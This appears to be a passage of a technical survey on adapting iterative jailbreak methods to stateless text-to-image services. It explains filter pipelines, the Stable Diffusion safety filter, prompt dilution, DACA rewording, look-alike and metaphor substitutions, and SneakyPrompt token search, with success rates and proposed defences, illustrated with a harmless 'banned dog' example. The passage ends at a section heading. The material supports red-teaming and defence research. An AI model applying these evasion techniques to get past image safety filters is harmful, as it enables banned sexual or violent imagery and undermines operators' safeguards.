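# Transferring iterative jailbreak methods from chat models to stateless text-to-image systems

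## How a text-to-image service handles a request and where memory can sit

Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. OpenAI counts 4 billion new images a week across its products (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). Operators forbid some kinds of picture, mainly sexual and violent ones, and put filters before and after the image model to stop them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what these safeguards are meant to prevent.

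Several jailbreaks of chat models work over many turns. The attacker sends a message, reads the answer and uses it to write the next message. Some of these attacks need the model to remember the earlier turns, while others need only the attacker to remember them. The two kinds should fare very differently against an image service that treats every request as the first. To explain why, this section follows a request through a service and looks for the points where information about earlier requests could be kept.

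"Text-to-image system" here means the generative model together with its filters, any prompt rewriter, and the user interface. The running example is a service that bans pictures of dogs. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng, et al., 2024) also substitutes cats and dogs for unsafe content, to avoid exposing readers to it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks the dog-banning service for a dog asleep on a porch. An input filter checks the text before the service generates an image. A crude filter is a blocklist, which catches the word "dog" and any related words on the list. A trained classifier classifies the sentence by its meaning, so it might also catch "a snoring spaniel". If the filter flags the text, the service refuses the request without generating an image.

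Many services also use a language model to rewrite the prompt. When a user reaches OpenAI's image generator through a chat model, the chat model revises the prompt automatically, and the service returns the new wording in a separate field. The interface in Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2* has a rewriting step, "prompt upsampling", that is on unless the caller turns it off. The generator therefore often works from words that the user never typed. Rewriting can undo an attacker's carefully chosen phrase, and testers may credit a result to a prompt that the generator never received. Testers cannot always check for this, because OpenAI's plain image interface returns no revised prompt for GPT image models.

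Next, a text encoder converts the final wording into numbers. The image model uses those numbers throughout the drawing process through cross-attention, which lets each region of the emerging picture draw on every part of the prompt. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, see this as a basic difference from chat. An attacker can wrap a question to a chat model in a long story, which may loosen the model's refusals while leaving little trace in the answer. An image model draws the story too, so every added phrase competes for space in the picture, and the content the user originally wanted can fade or vanish. This is known as semantic drift.

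Image generation starts from random noise. A diffusion model, the design behind most of the systems in this literature, predicts the noise that remains, removes some of it, and repeats. Black Forest Labs lets the caller set the number of steps from 1 to 50. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. The starting noise is normally new for each run, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

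An output filter inspects the finished image, and the service either releases it or refuses. Dong and colleagues describe services that refuse by returning a plain black picture. OpenAI filters all prompts and all generated images. When it blocks a request, it returns an error code, sometimes with the stage at which the block occurred (input or output) and a broad category such as violence.

An operator can also alter the image model itself so that it steers away from forbidden content, a case that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) include in their formal description of a service in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*. The user of the dog service would then get a porch with an empty rug and no refusal, and could not tell from the picture alone whether a defence was at work or the model had drawn badly.

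### What an outsider sees, and what counts as success

Nearly all experiments relevant to commercial services assume black-box access, meaning the attacker can send prompts and see the results but not the model's weights, the filters or their scores. Zhang and colleagues represent this as a function, Query(x), that returns either nothing or a picture M(x). Real services can return slightly more information. The note about input or output stage shows the caller which half of the pipeline blocked the request, although OpenAI withholds the classifier's internal labels and scores.

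Attackers also face a query budget, the maximum number of requests they may send. Dong and colleagues justify this limit by the price of each query and the risk of losing access. Price has become a weak constraint, at least at the cheaper settings. In OpenAI's worked example, one image uses 824 output tokens and costs about 2.5 cents, so a hundred attempts would cost roughly $2.50 plus a small charge for input. The risk of losing access is probably the more important reason now.

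A successful jailbreak has to meet two conditions at once. The prompt must get past the filters, and the picture must still show what the attacker originally wanted. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with $x_{sen}$ for the original forbidden prompt and $x_{adv}$ for the altered one:

$$\text{Query}(x_{adv}) \neq \text{None} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Sim}(M(x_{adv}),\, x_{sen}) > \tau$$

The new picture is compared with the original prompt. If a filter blocks dogs, a request for an empty meadow passes but produces a picture without the dog, which Zhao and colleagues call over-detoxification. A request for a dog in a meadow keeps the original content but is refused, which they call under-detoxification. Much of the work on image jailbreaks consists of looking for wordings that avoid both failures.

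Sim usually comes from CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained together on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Training pushes the embeddings of matching pairs to point in similar directions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the image embedding $u$ and the text embedding $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

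The cosine of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, while the cosine of two lists at right angles is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Some output filters also use this cosine to compare a finished picture with descriptions of banned content.

The cosine is a flawed test of success because it scores the whole scene. If the original prompt asked for a dog on a beach at sunset with sailing boats behind, a picture of the beach, sunset and boats may clear the threshold $\tau$ without the dog. It is therefore useful to distinguish the bypass rate from the attack success rate, since the first can be high while the second is low. The bypass rate is the share of prompts that get an image past the filters and meet a similarity threshold, whether or not the image is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a judge, either a person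 or another model, finds that the target produced the forbidden content.

### Statelessness, exactly

Write $x_t$ for everything the user submits in the $t$-th request, $y_t$ for the service's answer, and $r_t$ for the chance that enters along the way. A stateless target obeys

$$y_t = f(x_t,\, r_t)$$

where $r_t$ comes from a fresh draw that has nothing to do with earlier requests. A target with session memory obeys

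$$y_t = f(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1},\, x_t,\, r_t)$$

It stores earlier turns and uses them for the current answer. The attacker's rule is the same in both cases:

$$x_{t+1} = g(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_t, y_t)$$

A user can keep a record of earlier prompts and results even if the system keeps none. Iterative refinement, in which each new prompt takes account of earlier results, needs only this record, which the third equation describes. An escalation attack, which moves a conversation towards a forbidden request in small steps, needs the memory described by the second equation, because the early steps only have an effect if the system still has them when the last one arrives.

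The first equation has two consequences. The first is that a prompt's chance of success doesn't depend on the attempts that came before it. Suppose an attacker finds on the fortieth attempt a wording that gets a dog past the filter. The thirty-nine failures may have helped the attacker find that wording, but they didn't change the target, so a stranger can send it as a first request with the same chance of success. Dong and colleagues treat this as a separate threat, the re-use attack. In a real conversation, the fortieth message might not work without the previous thirty-nine.

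Repeated requests can also succeed by luck. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, then $k$ tries give at least one success with probability $1 - (1 - p)^k$. At $p = 0.1$, ten identical requests succeed at least once about 65% of the time. We should credit the rewriting in an attack that rewrites its prompt ten times only if the attack succeeds more often than that.

### Four places where memory can sit

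The word "memory" covers several different things in this literature, and it helps to ask who holds it and what it can affect.

Attacker memory is the record of past prompts, results and scores that an attacking program keeps. It may be a text file or a database used by a language model. The service cannot access or disable it.

A model's context is the input it receives for the current answer. A chat model seems to remember a conversation because its context includes the earlier turns each time it answers. Without those turns, the model has no memory of the conversation, because the conversation does not change its weights.

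The chat product around the model decides what goes into that context. It saves the conversation and feeds back all of it, a summary, or the parts that look relevant. Zhao and colleagues give this component its own place in the pipeline:

$$I = F_{out}(M(\text{Mem}(F_{in}(Q))))$$

Here $Q$ is the user's sequence of queries, $F_{in}$ and $F_{out}$ are the input and output filters, Mem is the memory component, M is the image model and $I$ is the picture. Without Mem, and with only one query in $Q$, the formula describes a stateless service.

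The last place memory can sit is in the provider's logs. Providers store requests for billing, debugging and safety work, and although they ordinarily don't feed these records to the image model, they can still use them to identify a persistent user. OpenAI recommends that developers attach a stable identifier for the end user, such as a hashed email address, to each image request, which makes it possible to link one person's requests even when each arrives alone. If a provider blocks an account because of its past requests, the system as a whole is no longer strictly stateless, although its generator still is. A later section covers this kind of monitoring as a defence.

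Logs are different from session memory, though people easily confuse them. Google's newer developer interface stores every interaction by default, but a later call uses a stored interaction only if the developer passes its identifier. A service can therefore keep a complete record of a user's requests without using it to answer the next one.

### Hard cases

A service remains stateless when the caller fixes the random seed, because the seed is part of $x_t$ and only replaces the random draw. It carries no information from earlier requests. Black Forest Labs lets callers supply a seed "for reproducibility", meaning that the same prompt should give the same picture again. A rewriter in front of the generator may add its own randomness, in which case the seed does not fix the output of the whole system. When everything is fixed, there is no point in resending the same prompt, but two wordings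 can be compared much more cleanly.

An editing interface is harder to classify. In xAI's *Image Editing* guide, last updated in November 2026, "multi-turn editing" means that the user submits each output as the input to the next edit. The definition correctly counts the service as stateless, because everything it needs is in $x_t$. But that label could mislead, since the image the user resubmits contains the results of earlier edits. The source image also doesn't have to come from the service, as xAI accepts any image at a public web address. An operator who wants to stop gradual changes across edits therefore has to check the incoming image as well as the text.

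Text generation works the same way. OpenAI describes each text generation request as independent and stateless, but explains that a developer can hold a conversation by resending the earlier messages with every new one. For an escalation attack, this is as good as memory, since the model receives the full conversation each time. Whether a chat attack carries over therefore depends less on what the provider stores than on whether a request has room for earlier turns. An endpoint that accepts only a single text prompt has very little room, because any history an attacker wants the model to have must fit inside that prompt.

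The last case is a chat assistant that calls a stateless generator. The assistant turns the conversation into a single prompt, and the generator draws an image from that prompt and keeps nothing. The system the user deals with is therefore stateful, even though the generator is stateless. If a user mentions a dog, then asks for a porch, and later asks for "the animal we talked about" asleep on it, the picture depends on the earlier conversation even though the generator has no access to it. A filter that checked only the latest message would miss the dog, but a filter on the assistant's finished prompt would have a much better chance of catching it.

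### What current services keep

The documentation of late 2026 shows the same image model behaving as a stateless target or as one with memory, depending on the interface.

OpenAI offers its image models, now at version 2.6, to developers in two ways. The Image API, which OpenAI recommends for a single generation or edit from one prompt, takes no conversation history, though an edit can include images. The Responses API puts a chat model in front of the image model and supports generating and editing images over many turns. To continue from an earlier turn, the developer either passes the previous response's identifier or includes earlier images in the context. By default, the chat model decides whether to edit an existing image or start a new one. OpenAI keeps these responses for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Developers can also use a conversation object, which has no 30-day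 limit and can be resumed in another session or on another device.

Google has moved further towards memory. *Nano Banana image generation*, Google's guide to its image models of that name, calls multi-turn conversation "the recommended way to iterate on images". The developer continues a conversation by passing the identifier of the previous interaction, and the server fetches the history. Google made the interface that works this way the default for its Gemini models in its *Interactions API* announcement. It retains interactions for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier. Developers who turn storage off can't continue a conversation by identifier, but they can still send the full history themselves. A first call without an identifier begins with no history. The older interface, generateContent, remains available and allows both single calls and chats.

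xAI and Black Forest Labs are closer to the stateless picture. xAI's procedure has the user resend the last image, as described above. The FLUX.2 interface accepts a prompt and up to eight input images and has no setting for earlier requests.

Image generators are therefore not all stateless, even when a program rather than a person in a chat window sends the requests. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues wrote that memory mechanisms exist only in online chat systems and that programming interfaces are "inherently stateless by design". According to the 2026 documentation, this is no longer true of OpenAI's and Google's interfaces as a whole. Some requests are still stateless, however. When a developer sends a single prompt to the Image API, the response does not depend on the previous prompt.

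A model's name is not enough to identify the target of an experiment. Zhao and colleagues describe ChatGPT as keeping the whole conversation and forwarding it to DALL·E 3. Attacking DALL·E 3 through that chat window therefore tests a different system from attacking it through single, separate requests. If an attack relied on earlier turns, its success in the chat window gives little reason to expect success with separate requests.

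## The Stable Diffusion filter and DACA: prompt dilution and prompt obfuscation

An attacker facing a stateless target has to put everything into a single prompt. Two methods from 2022 and 2023 do this in ordinary language. Prompt dilution adds unrelated detail so that the forbidden content counts for less in what a filter measures. At the dog-banning service, a user might ask for a crowded market square with a dog somewhere among the stalls. The word "dog" is still in the prompt, where even a blocklist will catch it, so dilution is mainly a problem for filters that check the finished image. Prompt obfuscation rewords the request so that its forbidden meaning is harder to detect, for example by describing the animal without calling it a dog. This is mainly a problem for the input filter.

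### Seventeen hidden concepts

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022 with an output filter. Anyone could read the filter's code, but its list of banned concepts held only CLIP embeddings, the numbers that CLIP's text encoder produces from a phrase, without the phrases themselves. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code what the filter did and then recovered most of the phrases.

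The filter ignores the prompt. CLIP's image encoder converts the finished picture into an embedding $u$ of 768 numbers, and the filter computes the cosine between $u$ and each of 17 stored embeddings $c_1, \ldots, c_{17}$. It returns a black picture if

$$\cos(u, c_i) > t_i \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

where the thresholds $t_i$ lie between 0.18 and 0.22. Three further embeddings stand for children. They never block a picture on their own, but when a picture comes close to one of them, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. A picture that scores 0.185 against a threshold of 0.19 would ordinarily pass, and in this case it would not.

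CLIP gives low scores even to a text and a picture that match, so thresholds near 0.2 are less strict than they seem for a measure that runs up to 1. Deng and Chen (2023), in *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*, had image models draw 100 harmless prompts and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.274 between prompt and picture. The filter therefore has to work within a narrow range of scores, and a modest drop is enough to get a picture through.

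CLIP always gives a phrase the same embedding, so Rando and colleagues could recover the phrases by guessing, much as one guesses a weak password. They ran the 10,000 most common English words and several lists of offensive terms through the text encoder and looked for any that had a cosine similarity of 1 with a stored embedding. One run took about a minute on a graphics card that rents for less than a dollar. They recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly, and their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. After publication, they learned of a plain list in a repository belonging to LAION, a group that publishes image datasets, which confirmed the result.

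All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex. None covered violence, so violent pictures passed the filter without any trick. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) later measured this gap. With 95 prompts selected for nudity, the filter cut the share of pictures showing it from 52.6% to 7.4%. With 250 prompts for violent or otherwise harmful scenes, the share of pictures showing such content fell only from 60.4% to 56.8%. According to *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open project for finding harmful outputs of image models, the filter flagged 40% of the images that people had marked as unsafe.

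The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 results. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP placed pictures of Trump near one of the banned concepts, which nobody could have known from the list of concepts because it contained only numbers.

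Many later attacks are tested against the Stable Diffusion filter, which doesn't look for violence. If a violent image gets past it, that doesn't show that the attacker's wording worked.

### Why extra detail hides a dog

A toy calculation shows how dilution works. It is illustrative, and the numbers don't come from a real filter. Let $d$ be a unit vector for "dog" and $b$ a unit vector for "background", at right angles to each other. Suppose the embedding of a picture is a mixture of the two:

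$$u = w\,d + (1-w)\,b$$

The weight $w$ is the dog's share of the mixture. Because $b \cdot d = 0$, the dot product of $u$ with $d$ is just $w$. The length of $u$ is $\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$, so

$$\cos(u, d) = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}$$

The cosine is 0.97 at $w = 0.8$, 0.71 at $w = 0.5$ and 0.24 at $w = 0.2$. As more is added to the scene, the similarity to the dog falls slowly at first and then much faster.

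The dog itself may be as sharp and recognisable as before, and a person looking at the market square would find it in a second or two. Dilution works because the filter compares a single summary of the whole scene with the word "dog", instead of searching the picture for a dog as a person would.

The mixture is a fair approximation of CLIP. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is CLIP ideal?* that in an idealised version of CLIP, the embedding of a picture with two objects must be the normalised sum of the two objects' separate embeddings. If the same rule holds for $n$ equally weighted objects whose embeddings are at right angles to one another, the cosine with any one of them is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four objects and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues also found that in COCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday photographs, the more labelled objects a photograph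 contained, the lower its average cosine with each label. Beyond six to eight objects, the score was no better than that of random noise.

We can combine the toy model with the real figures to estimate roughly how much dilution is enough. Suppose a picture of nothing but a dog scores 0.274 with the word "dog", and the threshold is 0.19. The score falls below the threshold when the toy cosine is less than 0.19/0.274, or about 0.69, which happens when $w$ is just under one half. The true point will vary between pictures, partly because unrelated backgrounds don't score exactly zero. Still, the estimate suggests that the dog doesn't have to be tiny for the filter to miss it.

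The weight also depends on where the object is in the picture. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared photographs in which an object was near the centre with photographs in which it was off to one side, and had CLIP choose among four descriptions of each picture's contents. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model, the version of CLIP inside the Stable Diffusion filter, chose correctly 94.2% of the time for central objects and 76.7% for the others. In one example, which shows a dog with a table, "dog" and "puppy" are among the strongest concepts in the embedding when the dog is in the middle, but not when it is at the edge. Chew and colleagues found that information about the object was still present in the patches of the picture and was lost in the last step, where the network condenses its information about each patch into one embedding.

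Some of this information remains even in the final embedding. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes simple classifiers trained to identify the attributes of particular objects from CLIP's image embeddings. Their accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, which is still well above chance. So part of the filter's weakness probably comes from relying on the cosine similarity between an image embedding and the embedding of a fixed phrase. A classifier trained on crowded scenes might extract more information from the same image embeddings.

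### How well dilution works, and what would stop it

Rando and colleagues gave examples of dilution but did not measure it over a large set of prompts. One prompt, which placed the forbidden subject inside a larger scene, evaded the filter about half the time. At that rate, at least one of three identical requests would succeed in seven cases out of eight.

Hsu and colleagues had less success with dilution, which worked in their test only when added to their own attack. Their program, Ring-A-Bell, searches for strings of words that recall a forbidden concept. In an appendix, they diluted one original prompt and ran it five times on DALL·E 2. It failed every time, and it failed five more times when they also altered the flagged word. The same dilution succeeded three times in five with a string from Ring-A-Bell, and five times in five when they also altered the flagged words. They write in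 the main text that dilution can improve the odds of evading safety checks.

Five failures are thin evidence, because a method that worked 30% of the time would still fail five times in a row in about one series out of six. Hsu and colleagues report that DALL·E 2 returned pictures for the original prompt but that these lacked the forbidden content, and they note that OpenAI had removed adult content from the model's training data. Dilution can hide forbidden content from an output filter, but it can't help if the image model doesn't draw that content. Stable Diffusion in 2022 drew what users asked for and relied on the filter to catch forbidden images, so it was an unusually favourable target for dilution.

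Rando and colleagues proposed three remedies. The first is to split the generated image into its components and check each one separately. In the toy model, a crop in which the dog has a weight of 0.9 has a cosine of 0.99 with "dog", however much else the full image contains. The second is to retrain CLIP to give explicit content more weight. The third is to add an input filter, since a diluted prompt still mentions the forbidden content. They also expected that carefully selecting the training data would prevent more misuse than any output filter, which is consistent with the DALL·E 2 result.

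Checking by parts is now a practical option. *Mirage* (2026) tests output filters, including three widely used ones that examine images at different levels of detail: a CLIP comparison, an image classifier and NudeNet. NudeNet detects particular exposed body parts, so extra scenery should affect it much less. Kang and colleagues went further by comparing every patch of an image with every word of a text and using a small network to interpret the resulting grid. This raised accuracy on a test of spatial relations from 30.5% to 62.6%, but lowered it on an ordinary classification task from 82.6% to 77.8%. They did not test the method as a safety filter.

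Simpler fixes are less reliable. Chew and colleagues drew red boxes around objects to direct CLIP's attention to them. This raised off-centre accuracy by as much as 40 percentage points in one model, but in ViT-L/14 it left off-centre accuracy unchanged and reduced accuracy on central objects from 94.2% to 87.6%. Checking a picture in parts also raises the risk of false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless crops and checks nine crops per picture, it will block nearly 9% of harmless pictures, assuming independent errors.

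### DACA: describing the parts instead of the whole

By the end of 2023, language models had replaced blocklists as the main obstacle. DALL·E 3 and Midjourney used them to check prompts, and they could detect a forbidden meaning even without a forbidden word. They also rejected the gibberish that had got past older filters. Deng and Chen designed the divide-and-conquer attack (DACA) for this kind of input filter.

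DACA uses a language model to split the intended scene into elements, such as the characters, their clothing, their actions, the things they hold and the background. The language model then rewrites any element that still sounds forbidden as a plain description of its appearance, and joins the descriptions into one fluent prompt. For the dog service, the prompt might mention a porch in the afternoon sun, a leather collar with a brass tag, a pair of long soft ears, four paws and a tail hanging over the top step. The prompt never uses the word "dog", but an image model that draws all of these things in one place will probably draw one.

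An input filter has to infer the picture from the text, and each sentence contains little that would trigger it, but the image model still combines the parts. *SurrogatePrompt* (2023), an earlier study of substituted phrases on Midjourney, attributes the success of such attacks to a mismatch between the filter's criteria and how the image model interprets the prompt. Deng and Chen similarly explain that many descriptions lead to much the same image, and a filter covers only some of them.

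Deng and Chen tested DACA on 100 prompts about violence, gore, crime, discrimination and erotic content, after confirming that the services refused all of them. Six language models then produced 3,600 rewritten prompts. On DALL·E 3, the share that passed ranged from 46.8% with the smallest model to 76.6% with the best. GPT-4 achieved 74.8% on DALL·E 3 and 64% on Midjourney, where the test was much smaller. On DALL·E 3, 92% of GPT-4's rewritten prompts about crime passed, but only 44% of those about erotic content did, which Deng and Chen attributed to stricter rules.

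These figures measure how often a prompt got past the filter, not how often the picture contained the forbidden scene. Deng and Chen call them bypass rates, but unlike the bypass rate defined in the first section, they don't include a test of similarity to the original prompt, which Deng and Chen measured separately with CLIP. Pictures from prompts they had selected for repeated use scored close to or above the 0.274 for harmless pairs, and pictures from prompts used once scored lower. As with the beach scene earlier, a high score doesn't prove that the picture contains the forbidden part.

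Deng and Chen tested repeated use, which bears on statelessness, by sending each of 180 successful prompts to DALL·E 3 ten more times. Half passed all ten times, and all passed at least six. The text was the same on each attempt, so the variation came from chance, probably in the language model that checked the prompts. The average pass rate reached 98% with one of the language models, but this isn't comparable with the 76.6% for single use, because they had already discarded the prompts that failed and selected from the rest for image quality.

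DACA needs neither a conversation nor feedback, because the language model writes the whole prompt before the attacker contacts the image service. With GPT-4, this costs about 3.5 cents per prompt. Deng and Chen also tried feeding one prompt to DALL·E 3 a sentence at a time and found that the pictures gradually came closer to the original request. This variant spreads the content over several turns, as Inception, covered in a later section, does against services with memory.

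An obvious defence is to have a language model summarise the long prompt and then check the summary. In informal tests by Deng and Chen, more than 95% of the summaries still passed. This is not very surprising, since a summary of harmless descriptions can be harmless too. To detect the dog, the summariser would have to work out what the finished picture would show. Deng and Chen considered checking the finished image a possible defence, but expected the cost and delay to discourage providers.

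### Look-alikes and metaphors

DACA's prompts are long, sometimes over 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, found a shorter method. They replace the forbidden word with the name of something that looks like it but means something else. If $P$ stands for how a thing looks to people and $S$ for what its name means, the substitute $b$ for a forbidden word $a$ should satisfy

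$$\text{Sim}(P(a), P(b)) \approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Sim}(S(a), S(b)) \ll 1$$

The komondor, a large Hungarian sheepdog with a white corded coat, looks like a mop. A user of the dog service could ask for a huge white mop lying on a porch, and a viewer might well take the result for a dog. The word "sheepdog" would not work because its meaning is too close to that of the banned word. The operator can't easily ban "mop", because people have legitimate reasons to ask for pictures of mops.

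This method suits images far better than chat. If someone asks a chat model how to groom a mop, the answer will be about mops and useless to a dog owner. In an image, the appearance is most of what the attacker wanted. However, it is harder to judge whether the attack succeeded, because the judge has to decide whether to count a mop that looks like a dog as a dog.

A language model chooses the substitutes. In an early trial, when asked for words with "similar visual perception", it proposed words with similar spelling, so Huang and colleagues had to explain the phrase with examples. They then compared the method with DACA and three attacks that produce odd-looking strings, using 100 prompts on six image systems. On average, 91.5% of their prompts passed, compared with 66% for DACA.

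That comparison makes DACA look worse than it is, because its average includes scores of 30% on DALL·E 2 and 2% on Hunyuan, where its prompts exceeded the length limits. On DALL·E 3, DACA scored 84% and the look-alike method scored 72%. All five attacks scored 100% on SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, so the results there don't show which is better. These figures are again based on prompts that passed, and no judge confirmed the content.

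Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to detect harmful prompts directly. It missed 12.2% of the original 1,000 and 43.8% of the rewritten ones. Rewriting therefore helps an attacker considerably, though GPT-4o still caught more than half of the rewritten prompts without special training for the task.

The metaphor-based method of Zhang and colleagues hides the meaning further. One language-model agent finds a figurative description of the forbidden content, a second chooses an artistic style that makes the intended reading more likely, and a third writes the prompt. For the dog service, the prompt might be "the old guardian of the porch dreaming of rabbits, in the style of a Victorian nursery book". The metaphor alone could describe a grandfather, but the style makes a dog more likely.

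Zhang and colleagues tested the three kinds of rewriting on the same targets, mostly an early version of Stable Diffusion behind various filters. They used 100 prompts each for sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content. The first figure in each table cell is the share of prompts that passed, and the second is the share that passed and produced a picture that a multimodal language model judged sensitive. The last row comes from a smaller test with 40 prompts.

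| Defence | DACA | Look-alikes | Metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 21% / 19% | 47% / 39% | 84% / 75% |
| Trained text classifier | 33% / 25% | 8% / 7% | 94% / 82% |
| GuardT2I, which rewrites prompts in clearer terms and checks the result | 79% / 65% | 78% / 66% | 91% / 82% |
| Stable Diffusion's own output filter | 98% / 74% | 92% / 72% | 100% / 82% |
| DALL·E 3 with all its safeguards | 65% / 50% | 55% / 45% | 95% / 78% |

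The look-alike method passed more than 90% of the time in its designers' tests, but only 8% of the time against a trained text classifier. The method replaces single words, so a classifier may still recognise the subject from the rest of the sentence. DACA's poor result against a simple blocklist is harder to explain, but its long prompts may just be more likely to contain a listed word.

The row for Stable Diffusion's output filter is weak evidence that rewording defeats image checks as easily as text checks. Three of the four subjects were not sexual, and the filter has no concepts for those, so the row provides little evidence about whether an output filter that covered all four subjects would stop these attacks.

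The metaphor method scores highest in every row, but the comparison isn't quite fair. DACA and the look-alike method write a prompt without querying the target. The metaphor method writes several dozen candidates, tries a few, trains a small statistical model to predict which of the rest will work, and continues until one succeeds or progress stops, typically using three to eight queries. Zhang and colleagues also ran this search with plain rewritten prompts that used neither metaphor nor style, against a text classifier and an image filter together. The judge found sensitive content in 66% of cases, compared with 81% for the full method and 27% for DACA against the same filters. Most of the lead over DACA therefore remains without the metaphors, and repeated attempts probably account for a good part of it.

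The program's record of queries and its store of earlier successes are attacker memory, so the method needs no memory in the image service.

### Too little change or too much

All of these methods involve the same trade-off. The more a method changes the prompt, the more likely the prompt is to pass the filter, but the less likely the image model is to draw the original content. Suppose, for illustration, that a light rewording passes the filter 20% of the time and keeps the content in 90% of the resulting pictures. It succeeds 18% of the time. A heavy rewording that passes 90% of the time and keeps the content in 20% of pictures has the same success rate. A moderate rewording, with 60% for each, succeeds 36% of the time.

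DACA often obscures a prompt so much that the picture loses the sensitive content. When its prompts passed Stable Diffusion's output filter in tests by Zhang and colleagues, the judge found no sensitive content in about a quarter of the resulting pictures. *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025), which compares several attacks on a system with both input and output filters, likewise reports that splitting a prompt into harmless components gets it past text checks but considerably weakens the attack. For example, a prompt that lists ears, paws and a collar can produce a pet-shop display instead of the intended animal.

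The attacker faces the opposite problem when the operator has altered the image model itself to steer it away from forbidden content, because such a model needs a strong hint before it will draw any. Zhang and colleagues tested the strictest setting of one such defence, Safe Latent Diffusion, and found sensitive pictures for 39% of DACA's prompts, 53% of look-alike prompts and 60% of metaphors. Ring-A-Bell, whose strings carry the forbidden meaning much more openly, reached 75%, but only 5% of its prompts passed the trained text classifier. Combining a text classifier with an altered model therefore makes the attack harder, since a prompt must hide the forbidden meaning from the classifier and still convey it strongly to the model.

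For dilution, the trade-off depends on how the filter measures the picture. If the filter compares the whole image, extra scenery lowers the dog's weight well before it makes the dog hard for a person to see, and the attack works when the amount of scenery falls between those two points. A filter that checks regions leaves few such amounts, because the dog can escape it only by becoming so small or indistinct that the attacker no longer has the intended picture.

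Metaphors ease the dilemma because their meaning is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues asked four language models to estimate the probability that a prompt was sexual. Openly sexual prompts scored near 1 and harmless ones near 0, while most metaphor-based prompts fell in between, typically from 0.2 to 0.7. They conclude that even recent models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 can't reliably detect these prompts from the text. But the scores also suggest a partial defence, since a filter that blocked everything above 0.2 would have stopped many of the metaphors and few of the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were sexual prompts with the explicit parts removed, so the test doesn't show how many harmless poetic requests such a filter would refuse.

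When Zhang and colleagues ran the same metaphor with different random seeds, some pictures contained nudity and others didn't. A defender who tests a prompt only once may therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. Because the text may not determine what the picture will show, Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the image as it forms and stopping the process if it starts to develop towards forbidden content.

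Simple rewording still works, even though language models have improved. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) describes several families of natural-language rewording that require neither optimisation nor knowledge of the model. An attacker can't know in advance how much rewording it takes to pass a particular filter, or how much a particular image model tolerates. With an unfamiliar service, the practical way to find out is to send a prompt, look at the result and adjust. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, trying the candidates one after another took 19 queries on average. Using earlier results to choose the next candidate reduced this to about 8 but slightly lowered the success rate.

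## SneakyPrompt and the search for adversarial tokens

DACA and similar attacks produce prompts that a person can read. An older line of attack, adversarial token search, uses a program to find a string that means nothing to a person but works in place of the forbidden word. The best-known example, *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), presented the first automated attack on the safety filters of image services.

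In the notation of the first section, the program has to solve

$$\max_x \ \text{Sim}(M(x),\, x_{sen}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Query}(x) \neq \text{None}$$

within a fixed query budget. The budget rules out trying everything, since CLIP's vocabulary has more than 48,000 tokens and there are over two billion strings of just two. In the strictest version of the problem, which *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026) studies, the attacker sees one combined verdict from all the filters and can't tell which of them blocked a prompt.

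### Why a nonsense word can produce a dog

Nonsense strings exploit the same mismatch between filter and image model as reworded prompts do. A blocklist catches only the words on it, while CLIP's text encoder splits any string, even a new one, into fragments from its vocabulary and computes an embedding from them. Some gibberish strings happen to get an embedding close to that of "dog", and the image model then generates a picture of a dog.

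Yang and colleagues describe the general case geometrically. A small region around the forbidden prompt's embedding contains prompts that would produce much the same picture. The filter's boundary between allowed and forbidden prompts cuts through this region, and any prompt in the region on the allowed side is a solution.

The measurements are consistent with this. SneakyPrompt puts the filters' scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts everything above 0.5 as forbidden. Against the four filters with graded scores, the original prompts averaged between 0.55 and 0.98 and the altered ones between 0.41 and 0.48, so the typical altered prompt was only just allowed.

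Newer filters are less vulnerable to token attacks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested such attacks against ShieldGemma, a language model that judges the intent of a whole sentence, and found that small token changes were less effective. But ShieldGemma and the image model's text encoder still process prompts differently. The encoder behaves more like a bag-of-words model, responding more to which words are present than to how they fit together.

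### How SneakyPrompt learns from a target that remembers nothing

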